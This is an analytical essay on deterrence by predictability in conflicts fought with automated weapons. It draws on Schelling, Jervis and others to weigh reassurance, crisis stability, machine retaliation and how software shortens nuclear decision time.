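# Deterrence by predictability: transparency, crisis communication and decision time in machine-paced conflict

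## Deterrence, reassurance and decision time

Deterrence by predictability is a proposal for preventing war between states whose armed forces rely on fast automated systems. Deterrence usually means discouraging an attack by threatening the attacker or making the attack fail. Under this proposal, a state also makes its responses and their limits predictable, so that a rival expects a response to aggression and expects to be safe if it holds back. The proposal also aims to protect decision time, which is the time responsible humans have between a usable warning and the last moment when a response can still take effect.

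In 1983, the Soviet early-warning system Oko signalled that American nuclear missiles were on their way. The watch officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors, and he correctly reported a malfunction. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, recounts the case and judges that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine over his own judgment. Oko used no machine learning, so ordinary automation was enough to produce the danger.

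### Threats, defences and promises

The standard distinction between deterrence by punishment and deterrence by denial comes from *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), in which the American political scientist Glenn Snyder set out to join deterrence and defense, two ideas that strategists had kept apart. Deterrence by punishment discourages an attack by threatening to retaliate, as when a state keeps missile submarines at sea so that it could destroy an attacker's cities even after losing its own. Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it unlikely to succeed, as when an island state mines its beaches and buys enough anti-ship missiles to sink most of an invasion fleet. Punishment depends heavily on what the rival thinks the defender will *choose* to do after the attack, while denial depends more on what the rival thinks the defender's forces can do.

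Neither one covers what happens to a rival that complies. Reassurance does, by convincing the rival that it will not be attacked or punished if it holds back. For example, a government might promise to leave a rival's nuclear silos alone as long as a war stays conventional. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, follows the strategist Thomas Schelling in treating reassurance as part of deterrence rather than an alternative to it, because a state that expects punishment whatever it does has no reason to comply. Lonergan adds that automation makes threats more credible but reassurance less so. Speed makes a punishment harder to thwart, but a promise of restraint is less convincing when nobody can halt the punishment.

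A crisis can be stable when threats and promises both work. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first. Two states whose missile submarines would survive any surprise attack come close to it, because both can wait without losing the ability to retaliate. They could still go to war, but only if at least one of them wanted to.

### Escalation that nobody chose

Strategists distinguish two ways a conflict can escalate without anyone deciding that it should. Inadvertent escalation happens when one side acts deliberately but does not foresee the effect on its rival. In 1950, for example, United Nations forces advanced into North Korea, and China, which found the advance intolerable, entered the war. Accidental escalation comes from an act that no responsible authority intended. On 24 August 1940, a few German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin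 the next night, and the exchange helped bring on the Blitz.

When machines do the shooting, it is easy to lose the difference between inadvertent and accidental escalation, because the rival sees the same damage in both cases. If a drone destroys a radar on the orders of a commander who did not know that it also served the rival's nuclear warning network, the escalation is inadvertent. If the drone's software mistook the radar for something else and fired when no one wanted it to, the escalation is accidental.

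Threats do little to prevent accidental or inadvertent escalation, because neither starts with a decision to escalate. Preventing accidents takes reliable equipment, clear orders and trained crews. To prevent inadvertent escalation, one side has to learn where the other's thresholds lie, which can be difficult. In 1950 Beijing tried to signal that it would intervene, but the signal was too subtle and Washington missed it. A state may also have good reason to keep its thresholds secret, because they often mark its weak points. In the 1980s the American political scientist Barry Posen could warn that NATO attacks on Soviet radars and missile submarines might make Moscow fear a disarming nuclear strike, but no Soviet leader could comfortably have said so.

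### The security dilemma

Even states that want nothing from each other can frighten each other into war because of the security dilemma, in which many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasts this with life inside a country, where a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone except burglars. Britain, by contrast, needed a fleet big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a fleet of that size could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. Before the First World War, the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, pointed out that no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin, but the Germans knew that their colonies and trade were still vulnerable to the Royal Navy.

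Jervis uses Rousseau's stag hunt to show how the dilemma works between states that would all prefer peace. Hunters who cooperate trap a stag and eat well, but if one of them runs off after a rabbit, the rest get nothing. Each hunter's first choice is the joint hunt, followed by catching the rabbit while the others stay at their posts, then everyone chasing rabbits, and finally staying while someone else defects. Even though they all prefer the joint hunt, a hunter may still defect out of fear that another will.

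An example with illustrative numbers shows what drives the fear. Suppose mutual restraint in a crisis is worth 4 to each side, striking a restrained rival 3, and mutual attack 2. Let *x* be the value of holding back while the rival strikes, and *p* the probability that the rival holds back. Restraint is the better choice when 4*p* + *x*(1 − *p*) is greater than 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *p* > (2 − *x*)/(3 − *x*). If *x* is 1, a state needs to be more than 50% confident that its rival will hold back. If a surprise attack would be ruinous and *x* falls to −7, it needs to be more than 90% confident. The threshold rises because misplaced trust does more harm, without either side becoming more aggressive.

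Decision time matters because it reduces the harm a state suffers if it is cheated. States that a surprise attack cannot destroy, Jervis writes, have a "margin of time and error", so they need not act on the first ambiguous sign of menace and can let the other side move first. He compares Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, protected by the sea, could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions. Austria was surrounded by strong powers and would have been in grave danger if it had waited that long, so it interfered early and frequently in its neighbours' affairs. But a state that is safe because it is stronger than everyone else can use its safety to bully them. For Jervis, the best situation is one in which being cheated does a state little harm and a general breakdown of cooperation does it a great deal.

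### Too little threat and too much fear

In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) described two opposite errors that lead to war. In what he called the World War II model, an aggressor underestimates other powers' willingness to fight and mistakes their compromises for weakness. In the spiral model, or World War I model, two states that could have settled their differences exaggerate each other's hostility, and each confirms the other's fears by relying on threats. Threats that would stop an aggressor alarm a state that is merely frightened, while concessions would calm the frightened state but encourage the aggressor.

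Jervis warns that the two world wars are poor examples of the models they are used to illustrate. Hitler would have fought even if he had read his opponents correctly, and the judgments of intentions before 1914 may have been broadly accurate. A rising exchange of threats also does not prove that fear is causing the conflict. Tension between the United States and Japan grew throughout the 1930s because Japan would not give up its dominance of China and the United States would not accept it. The spiral reflected a real conflict that better information would not obviously have removed.

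Jervis thinks, though, that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. Leaders know that their own motives are peaceful and assume that everyone else can see it. As American troops approached the Chinese border in 1950, Secretary of State Dean Acheson was confident that China would not intervene, because he thought the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat to them. Threatening acts are also more dramatic than cooperative ones, which can look like nothing is happening. If that is right, restraint will often go unnoticed, so a state that wants credit for it has to make it visible.

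Since nobody can be sure of a rival's intentions, Jervis recommended policies that would not fail disastrously if a government misjudged those intentions, which meant combining firmness with reassurance. He admitted that neither governments nor scholars had worked out how to do this. Deterrence by predictability is one attempt to combine them.

### What machine-paced conflict covers

Machine-paced conflict is conflict in which automated systems sense, decide and act faster than humans can review each step. Missile defence is the oldest clear case, because an interceptor battery may have only seconds to engage. It also shows the danger. Horowitz cites the friendly-fire deaths of 2003, when operators of the American Patriot system wrongly trusted its identification of friend and foe. Drones are another example when they manoeuvre, evade countermeasures and close in on targets by themselves.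 Some are autonomous weapon systems, which select and engage targets without further human action once activated. In cyber operations, software can find weaknesses and exploit or repair them at a scale no human team could match.

Decision-support software also belongs to this group, though less obviously, because it doesn't fire weapons. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) describes the American Maven system, which picks out and classifies targets in large amounts of battlefield data, and Israel's Gospel and Lavender, which use satellite images, intercepted communications and drone footage for targeting. Such tools speed up the work around commanders and bring them decisions at a faster rate.

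Machine-paced conflict can still involve people, and public evidence suggests that most systems in use in 2026 have a human somewhere in the chain. The firmest commitments to human control concern nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a presidential decision on nuclear use, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. The human role in conventional forces is less settled. A person may have to approve each action (in the loop), may supervise and be able to intervene (on the loop), or may do neither. A human in the chain may still have very little time to decide, as when an officer with formal authority over an interception has only ten seconds to approve it.

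### The proposal and its two claims

Deterrence by predictability involves two claims that people often conflate. The first is that foreseeable conduct deters, and the second is that more decision time prevents mistaken war. Predictability and decision time do not always occur together. A government could truthfully announce that a machine will retaliate within seconds of any attack. Its conduct would be perfectly foreseeable, but its leaders would have no time to decide. A secretive government with slow forces would have plenty of time, though its rivals would not know what to expect.

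The argument for predictable conduct is that a rival is less likely to make a fatal error if it knows what will and will not trigger a response. Deterrence depends on the costs a rival expects and how likely it thinks they are. Jervis (1982), in *Deterrence and Perception*, explains that deterrence can fail if the two sides hold different beliefs about either. Clear rules can correct a rival's mistaken estimate of the probability, but they help less when the defender has misjudged what the rival values, as in the story of Br'er Rabbit, who wanted to be thrown into the brier patch. There is also an old argument, made famous by Schelling, that a threat can work because it leaves something to chance.

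The case for decision time is more intuitive. With time, an officer can check a second sensor and a president can telephone the other capital. Drawing on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic judgment and slow, deliberate thought, Horowitz argues that speed pushes leaders towards the fast kind. He also notes that faster machines could lengthen decision time, because software that recognises a missile launch sooner would give people more time to respond.

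Mistaken wars may be too rare for this to matter much. An analysis from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts have begun without policymakers' authorization (CNAS, 2024). Even 1914 is an uncertain example. The belief that whoever struck first would gain a major advantage made war hard to avoid once the crisis was severe, but Jervis suspects that Germany would probably have fought without that belief. This is a serious objection, but the historical record comes almost entirely from conflicts that moved at human speed. It also leaves out wars that did not happen because someone like Petrov had time to doubt a warning.

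### Confidence-building measures

The practical tools for both claims are mostly confidence-building measures (CBMs). These are usually voluntary steps that reduce the risk of misreading a rival, such as exchanging information or notifying a neighbour before a missile test. Horowitz traces them to the Cold War, when adversaries who agreed on little else shared an interest in avoiding accidental and inadvertent war. Around 1900, the great powers had debated arms control for submarines, air-delivered weapons, exploding bullets and poison gas, with mixed results (CNAS 2021). CBMs require less of states than a weapons ban does, because they can leave the weapons in place and address what rivals believe about them. But a rival may take the effort to avoid misunderstanding as reluctance to fight, and push harder.

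Four kinds of measure are relevant to the proposal. Delays, limits and encounter rules protect decision time directly by slowing automated forces down or keeping them apart. Disclosure gives rivals the information they need to foresee how autonomous systems will behave. Crisis communication includes hotlines and incident channels. Hotlines are standing direct links between governments or military commands, while incident channels, such as those the United States and China set up in 2026, are for reporting a specified kind of accident or unauthorised act. Shared early warning lets rivals exchange sensor data or notices about launches and other events that either side might otherwise mistake for an attack.

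## Can predictability deter? The argument and its limits

The claim that foreseeable conduct deters depends on five premises:

1. Some states attack out of fear, although they would rather have peace.
2. Foreseeable conduct reduces that fear.
3. A state that would attack for gain expects the attack to cost more than it wins.
4. Either kind of state believes that it will be safe if it holds back.
5. Knowing the rules does not make it much easier to get round them.

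### Fear that feeds on itself

Thomas Schelling's RAND Corporation paper *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) analyses how fear alone could start a war. In his example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both want the burglar to leave, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling reprinted the paper in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), directly after *The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance*, a chapter that defends a certain kind of unpredictability.

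Suppose a state would lose 100 if its rival struck first, 40 if it struck first itself, and nothing if neither struck. If the state puts the chance that the rival will strike at *p*, its expected loss from waiting is 100*p*. That loss is greater than 40 once *p* exceeds 0.4, so the state attacks even though it gains nothing from the war. At *p* = 0.5, for example, it prefers a certain loss of 40 to an expected loss of 50.

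Each side's fear can then increase the other's. Suppose both start from a 10% chance that the other will attack for reasons unrelated to fear, such as a rogue commander or a faulty sensor. That is too low to justify a strike but high enough to make both sides put forces on alert, and alerts make a mistaken attack more likely. If each percentage point of danger that one side perceives adds 0.8 of a point to the chance that it will attack, both sides have to raise their estimates from 10% to 18%. An 18% danger justifies a higher alert, which raises the estimates to 24%, then 30%, 34%, 37%, 39.5% and 42%. The seventh revision passes 40%, which gives both sides a reason to strike.

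With a starting danger *a* and a feedback of *k*, the estimates climb towards *a*/(1 − *k*), which here is 50%. Predictability can lower either *a* or *k*. A government can lower *a* by showing that no single officer can launch its weapons, and *k* by showing that its forces never fire on a single warning, however tense things are. Halving *a* to 5%, or cutting *k* to 0.6, would hold the estimates at 25%, and neither side would strike. This only works if the truth is reassuring, because a state that learns that the danger really is 45% has a better reason to attack than before.

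Schelling found that the spiral does not occur between players who calculate coolly and know the same facts. If both sides know that the outside danger is 10%, and that neither would strike at a danger below 40%, neither has to fear a pre-emptive attack, and fear of the other's fear adds nothing to the danger. In his own example, peace was worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, and suffering one −0.5. With a 20% chance of irrational attack on each side, waiting was worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both waited. When he raised the chance to 80% for one side only, the other attacked in self-defence, and the first side, foreseeing this, attacked too. This is good theoretical support for predictability, because shared knowledge of the risks stops the fear from compounding.

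The spiral returns if people shoot from nervousness or depend on a fallible warning system. A radar crew may mistake a bomber for a seagull, or the reverse. To miss fewer bombers, it has to act on less evidence, which means more false alarms. So even a calm government responds to rising danger in a way that makes a mistaken attack more likely, and its rival does the same. This version of the spiral fits automated forces well, because their alarm threshold can be a software setting. That setting is hard for a rival to see. Schelling pointed out that an inspector can examine radars but can't observe how long a government will wait to be sure.

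He therefore put more weight on physical arrangements. Two business partners who distrust each other can put separate padlocks on the vault, and if one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. Forces that can survive an attack provide the margin for error that Jervis described. If a state hardens its silos and cuts the damage it would suffer in a first strike from 100 to 50, it attacks only when *p* exceeds 0.8. If the damage is below 40, attacking is not worthwhile however much the state fears a strike. Survivable forces weaken the incentive to attack out of fear, which is much of what predictability is supposed to do, and they do not require a state to trust its rival.

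Fear of this kind seems to start few wars. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter looked at interstate wars since 1816 and counted only three as pre-emptive: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and the Six-Day War of 1967. Two of the three, however, were among the bloodiest wars of the twentieth century.

### The opportunist

Some states would attack to gain something. Suppose an opportunist would gain 30 from an attack and faces an expected penalty of 20. An attack leaves it 10 ahead, so it attacks. Reassurance would not stop it, because it isn't acting out of fear.

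Whether predictability helps depends on why the opportunist expects a penalty of 20. Suppose retaliation would inflict a loss of 40 and the opportunist puts the chance of it at 50%. If the defender would always retaliate, convincing the opportunist of this raises the expected penalty to 40, and the attack is no longer worthwhile. If the defender would retaliate only half the time, the truth leaves the expected penalty at 20. Candour can even do harm when the opportunist overestimates the chance of retaliation. An opportunist that guessed 80% would expect a penalty of 32 and hold back, but learning that the true figure was 50% would lower the expected penalty to 20 and make the attack worthwhile.

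Predictability helps deterrence when a rival underestimates the response and weakens it when the rival overestimates the response. A defender with a weak response therefore has to strengthen it before making it predictable. It could threaten harsher punishment, so that retaliation inflicts a loss of 70 instead of 40. At a 50% chance of retaliation, the expected penalty would then be 35, which exceeds the attacker's expected gain of 30. Or it could use denial to halve the attacker's chance of success, which would cut the expected gain to 15, below the existing expected penalty of 20.

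In the closest published argument for predictable autonomous weapons, deterrence requires both a capable response and a rival who knows about it. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, imagines a naval blockade by uncrewed vessels that fire on any foreign craft within a set distance. He thinks the situation is most stable when the vessels reliably do this and the approaching fleet knows it. If the defender has advertised reliable vessels but never properly tested them, the blockade is a bluff that works only until the rival finds out. If the vessels work but the rival doubts it, the rival may come too close and be fired on, which neither side wanted. Sacks concludes that open testing serves deterrence better than secrecy, though it also gives rivals information they can exploit. His framework is based on reasoning alone, without cases or experiments,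 and it concentrates on what happens to a fleet that crosses the line, although deterrence also depends on what the fleet expects if it turns back.

### The assurance dilemma

Strengthening a threat can weaken the reassurance that has to go with it. Suppose the defender makes retaliation certain, raising the opportunist's expected penalty for attacking from 20 to 40. If the military build-up also convinces the opportunist that it has a 50% chance of suffering the same loss without attacking, then attacking adds only 20 to its expected loss, and a gain of 30 still makes the attack worthwhile. If *t* is the chance of punishment after an attack, *u* the chance of punishment without one, *L* the loss and *g* the gain, the threat works only when (*t* − *u*)*L* is greater than *g*, so raising *t* doesn't help if *u* rises by the same amount.

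The political scientist Reid Pauly describes an "assurance dilemma" in *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to his book *The Art of Coercion* (2025). He argues that what a government does to make its threats credible undermines its assurance that it will not punish a rival that complies. *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula*, Pauly's policy brief for the Toda Peace Institute, distinguishes this conditional assurance from a general message of goodwill. A government that is coercing a rival does intend to harm it under some conditions, and has to persuade the rival that it will not do so under any others.

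Many threats by powerful states fail. Pauly reports that American threats have succeeded 18, 29 or 31% of the time, depending on how one counts. He gives three reasons why a target may expect punishment whatever it does. It may face several demands at once, so that giving way on one brings no relief. It may face several opponents, and an agreement with one does not bind the others. Its concessions may also reveal past misdeeds and invite new threats. In the 1990s, for example, Saddam Hussein came to believe that compliance would never lift the sanctions on Iraq, and told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or without them.

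During the 2003 negotiations with Libya, the invasion of Iraq and the capture of Saddam Hussein made American threats about as credible as threats can be. Pauly finds that Muammar Qaddafi responded by demanding assurances, and that he gave up his nuclear programme only after Washington and London had worked to provide them. Eight years later, American and British air power helped to overthrow him. Iran's conduct in 2003 fits the theory less well, because it scaled back its weapons work under the threat of force although nobody had tried to reassure it. Pauly answers that the concession was only partial, since Iran moved to activities that were easier to deny and then tentatively sought assurances.

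*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) reports a survey experiment in which 1,028 Americans read about an imaginary crisis, set in 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognise its sovereignty over islands that Japan administers. Some respondents read that China was the stronger power in the region, others that the United States was. Some also read that China had kept an earlier deal with Vietnam over the Paracel Islands, others that it had made further demands. Chinese strength made the threat more believable and the assurance less so, while a record of restraint made the assurance more believable. Respondents were more willing to accept the demand when they believed both. The pattern matches what the theory predicts, but the respondents were members of the public, so the size of the effects may not carry over to governments.

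These studies are mainly about forcing a rival to *do* something, such as hand over a weapons programme. Deterrence is easier in one respect, because the defender can show restraint in advance by leaving the rival alone. Cebul and colleagues note that Schelling also saw this, and that assurances seemed to need no deliberate effort during the Cold War. That is harder to assume when forces are on automated alert near a rival's coast, where the rival cannot tell a patrol from preparations for an attack.

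A state that wants to look restrained faces further obstacles. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that good intentions are systematically harder to signal than a willingness to fight. A rising power has reason to behave well while it is weak, whatever it plans to do later, so its good behaviour proves little. Many reassuring acts also leave an honest state exposed, and its reluctance to perform them looks like bad faith. A rival also may not know which issue motivated a conciliatory act, so it cannot tell whether the restraint extends to the issues it cares about most.

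Automated forces also make restraint harder to check. Dismantling a missile base takes months and is visible by satellite, but a government can change the settings of an autonomous system overnight. Ngô Di Lân, in a commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, expects that faster decision cycles will make old reassurances obsolete and that leaders will have to repeat them more often. A published rule helps because each time the forces follow it in an encounter, they add to a record that the rival can check. Cebul and colleagues argue that a state can build a reputation for restraint without weakening its threats, so a stronger state has more reason to build one.

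### Leaving something to chance

Schelling also made the best-known argument on the other side. Some threats are hard to believe because carrying them out would be a disaster for everyone. No one expects a government to start a nuclear war over a border town, but it can station troops there, where a clash might grow into a war that neither government could stop. Schelling compares this to two people in a rowing boat. If one threatens to drown them both unless the other rows, his companion will not believe him, but if he starts rocking the boat, his companion has a good reason to row.

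The risk has to be modest, because both sides are exposed to it until one gives way. A 1% chance of catastrophe each week, to use one of Schelling's figures, adds up to about 18% over 20 weeks and 41% over a year. A small risk also leaves room for mistakes. If a rival cannot stop in time, a government that has threatened certain war has to fight or lose its credibility, whereas one that has created a one-in-twenty chance of war will probably avoid it.

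This argument is much narrower than the advice to keep the enemy guessing. Schelling warned that a government which merely says it may or may not respond has admitted that it will be free to do nothing, and the rival may guess that it would prefer to. The uncertainty has to lie in events that the government cannot fully control, and the rival needs to understand that its aggression increases the danger and that backing off reduces it. So a threat that leaves something to chance still depends on a good deal of predictability, since only the final outcome is left open.

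Automated forces can add plenty of chance without adding any of this leverage. If a swarm of drones might mistake a fishing fleet for an invasion on any given day, the rival gains little by behaving well. In the terms used above, the drones raise *u* along with *t*. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, thinks the danger of blundering into nuclear war outweighs any likely bargaining advantage. He admits that his argument, like Schelling's, is mostly deductive. Against his own view, he adds that when the danger comes from machinery or events, a crisis becomes less of a contest of wills, and a leader may lose less face by stepping back.

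### Ambiguity and the madman

Governments also use ambiguity to restrain two sides at once. The United States has long declined to say whether it would fight for Taiwan, because a firm promise might encourage a Taiwanese government to declare independence and a firm refusal might encourage Beijing to invade. Predictability works less well here because both sides hear the same announcement. A conditional promise could in principle restrain both, but Washington would have to define in advance what counts as a provocation, and each side could then dispute the definition.

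There is also a purely military argument for unpredictability. Sacks cites a 2013 publication in which the Chinese military's Academy of Military Science held that new concepts and doctrine can strengthen deterrence by making an adversary's assessments less certain. Sacks allows that a weapon might deter because nobody knows what it will do, but he prefers to apply unpredictability to the wider conduct of operations, by revealing an impressive new system in an exercise and leaving the rival to wonder what else there is. This is compatible with predictable rules, since a navy can be open about when it will fire while keeping the locations of its submarines secret.

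The madman theory, the most extreme argument for unpredictability, holds that a leader who seems irrational can win concessions because rivals will believe threats that a sane leader would never carry out. The name comes from Richard Nixon, who, as his chief of staff H. R. Haldeman recalled, wanted North Vietnam to think he might do anything to end the war. In October 1969 Nixon ordered a secret nuclear alert that he intended Soviet intelligence to notice. The Soviets did not get him the concessions he wanted from North Vietnam, and it is not clear that their leaders understood the alert's purpose.

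One failure doesn't settle the question, but broader evidence is not encouraging either. *Crazy Like a Fox?* (McManus, 2021) found that a reputation for madness hurt leaders' general deterrence, meaning their ability to discourage challenges in the first place. In crises the reputation sometimes hurt too, though it could help under certain conditions. The assurance dilemma offers an explanation. A leader who might do anything makes frightening threats, but he might also attack a rival that has met all his demands.

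In *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (2019), McManus distinguished between the kinds of madness that observers attribute to leaders. She argued that the most useful kind belongs to a leader who calculates rationally but has extreme preferences about one issue. Such a leader is quite predictable, because rivals know what he is fanatical about and that they can avoid trouble by leaving it alone.

### Acting just below the line

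A rival that knows exactly what triggers a response also knows what it can do without provoking one. Schelling worried about aggression in "moderate bites", each too small to justify a war. Suppose a defender guarantees a penalty of 40 for any seizure worth more than 6. An opportunist can then make five seizures worth 6 each and gain 30 without any penalty.

Syria is an example of this, because the American threat worked where it was clear but left a good deal of room for lesser attacks. In 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, the threat of American air strikes helped to persuade the Syrian government to give up its declared chemical weapons. Its forces then repeatedly used chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical that they could keep, in smaller attacks. The United States struck the government with missiles only in April 2017, after another sarin attack.

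The obvious remedy is to punish every seizure, however small. If each seizure worth 6 to the attacker brings a penalty of 8, dividing the attack into smaller steps gains nothing. Such a rule is still predictable, and threats of small penalties are easier to believe than threats of large ones. But the defender has to impose the penalty every time, and each confrontation adds to the risk of an accident. Schelling instead pictured a series of tripwires, each carrying a somewhat greater risk of war than the last, so that no step is obviously safe.

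Vague lines are also risky, however, because a frightened state may cross one by accident. The best compromise is probably to be exact about what is safe and less exact about the response to everything else. A coastguard could guarantee that it will never act against ships that stay at least 12 miles away and promise to respond to every closer approach, but not disclose what the response would be. This would reassure cautious captains without giving opportunists a list of approaches that would go unpunished.

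A sharp automatic threshold is easy to probe. A rival can send cheap uncrewed craft towards it and map the boundary by seeing which ones come under fire, at almost no risk. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* warns that escalation would become harder to control if states threatened automated fire against intrusions into airspace or contested waters. Probing is part of the reason, because an intruder that misjudges the boundary by a few hundred metres may trigger a response that no human on either side has considered.

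### Retaliation by machine

The extreme case of a predictable threat is a device that retaliates by itself. Schelling imagined a little black box with a roulette wheel inside. Its owner sets it going, tells Moscow the exact probability that it will provoke total war on any given day, and proves that nothing can stop it until Moscow meets his demands. Schelling noted that the more automatic the box is, the less reason the enemy has to test the owner's nerve.

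An automatic retaliation system deters only if the rival knows about it. Keeping it secret also adds the danger that the rival will trigger it unknowingly. The Soviet Union nevertheless built a semi-automatic system called Perimetr in the 1980s, to ensure that its missiles would still launch if an American strike killed its leaders, and kept it secret. It could hardly have deterred Washington. But it may have protected decision time without making Soviet conduct more predictable, since leaders who are sure of retaliating have less need to launch on an ambiguous warning.

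Johnson observes that an advertised device removes doubt about whether a human being would carry out the threat, but he also points to false alarms, corrupted data, hacking and attacks that a third party stages in someone else's name. These can trigger the device however clearly its owner has explained the rules. A perfectly automatic threat can therefore fail to deter, because retaliation does not depend enough on whether the rival attacks. Suppose an opportunistic rival gains 30 by attacking and loses 40 in the retaliation that is certain to follow. If the device also has a 30% chance of firing when the rival has done nothing, holding back already carries an expected loss of 12. Attacking adds only 28 to that loss, which is less than the 30 the rival stands to gain.

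### Programs that read each other

Schelling's box has a known rule, but it does not examine its rival's. *Program Equilibrium* (2004), by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, uses the prisoner's dilemma to study what happens when each side can examine the other's rule. In this game, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 3 to each player and mutual betrayal 1, while a player who betrays a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the victim with 0. Two rational players who play once and choose independently end up with 1 each.

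Tennenholtz let each player submit a computer program that reads the other's program before it chooses. One such program cooperates if the other is an exact copy of itself and otherwise betrays. If both players submit it, both get 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program detects the difference and betrays, so the player who changed gets at most 1. Neither has a reason to switch, so cooperation is stable even though the game is played only once. The players don't need to trust each other, because each can read the program that will actually make the other's choice.

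Cooperation that depends on two programs having identical text is fragile, since one extra space would end it. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), designed programs that cooperate when they can prove that the other program will cooperate with them. Such programs can cooperate even when their code differs. But readable code does not guarantee cooperation. Two programs that never cooperate are also in equilibrium, and Tennenholtz showed that programs can sustain lopsided bargains as well as fair ones.

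The result shows what full predictability could achieve between states, but each government would have to know that the code it had read was the code in use, that nobody would change it later, and that no general could override it. A neural network is also much harder to read than a few lines of logic, because its behaviour comes from millions or billions of learned numbers. Finally, weapons code usually contains information that would help an enemy defeat the weapon, unlike the programs in Tennenholtz's game.

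### When the argument goes through

A rule of conduct has to deter both frightened states and opportunists. In the running example, a frightened state waits as long as it thinks the chance of an unprovoked attack is below 40%. An opportunist is harder to deter, and the less sure it is of retaliation, the surer it has to be that it won't be attacked if it holds back. It would gain 30 by attacking and lose 40 if the other side retaliated. If retaliation is certain, it holds back only if it thinks the chance of suffering the same loss anyway is below 25%. If retaliation is only 90% certain, that limit falls to 15%.

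The size of the penalty comes first, so a defender whose real response would be too weak should strengthen it before explaining it. Leaders who promise restraint must also control everything that could break the promise, including allies, local commanders and software. The rule should cover small aggressions as well as large ones and describe what is safe more precisely than what is dangerous. The rival must be able to check at least part of the rule.

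The disclosed conduct also has to last long enough to matter. In *From Crisis Management to Chaos Management*, Laird (2026) argues that AI may improve military capabilities in sudden jumps and destroy the stable baselines that crisis managers used to rely on. Laird still thinks transparency becomes more valuable in such conditions, because coordinating with a rival to avoid inadvertent escalation may matter more than a temporary advantage from secrecy. Both points seem right. A disclosure that describes last year's software is of little use, so governments would have to keep updating what they tell each other, or promise limits that stay the same when the software changes.

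The argument that predictability deters is most convincing for two powers whose forces can survive a first strike and whose main worry is an accident or a misreading. It is least convincing against a government that wants a particular territory, believes it can win quickly and expects its chances to get worse. The United States and China have a real conflict over Taiwan and also share an interest in keeping a collision between two drones from starting a war. Predictable rules could help keep such a collision from escalating, even if they did nothing to settle the conflict over Taiwan, as long as someone has time to apply them.

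## How automated forces shorten the time to decide

A long-range missile fired from Russia would reach the United States in about half an hour, and the American president would have perhaps seven minutes of that time to decide what to do. The table below uses the times from Blair's (2019) minute-by-minute account, *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, and adds what faster software could change at each step.

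| Step | Minutes after launch | What software could change |
|---|---|---|
| Detection by satellite | 1 | Very little, since the satellite sees the rocket's heat almost at once |
| Processing and first assessment | 1–4 | A good deal, by sorting signals and comparing them with known launches |
| Notifying and briefing the president | 4–10 | Some of it, by preparing the briefing, though people still have to come to the phone |
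| Confirmation by radar | 10–15 | Very little, since the missile must first rise above the radar's horizon |
| Consultation and decision | 10–17 | The layout of the options, but not the time a person needs to weigh them |
| Order | 17–20 | A minute or two, at the cost of some checks |
| Execution | 20–27 | Very little |

### Where the minutes go

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) and Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, both estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide, while NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, estimates two or three at best. The deadline exists because the United States can fire its land-based missiles only until the incoming warheads destroy them. Its submarines would survive, and in Blair's timeline they start firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, after the first warheads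 have landed. A president willing to lose the silos could therefore wait for proof of an attack, so part of the time pressure is a policy choice.

Suppose software made the first assessment instantaneous and halved the six minutes of notification and briefing. The president could start deliberating at minute 4 instead of minute 10, but the radars would still detect nothing until about minute 10, so the president would have only a single satellite report to consider during the six extra minutes. Saving two minutes between the decision and the launch would help more with checking the warning, because it would move the deadline for deciding from minute 17 to minute 19, after the radars have reported. But the steps after the decision also protect against mistakes. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces, retransmitted a practice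 launch order as a real one.

A missile launched from a submarine near the coast leaves much less time. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, reports that an American radar system of the 1960s could give only three to seven minutes' warning of such a launch. If the missile flies for 15 minutes, Blair's timeline leaves no time for the decision, because ten minutes pass before the president starts to deliberate and another five pass between the decision and the first American launch. In this case, faster processing might give the president three or four minutes to decide.

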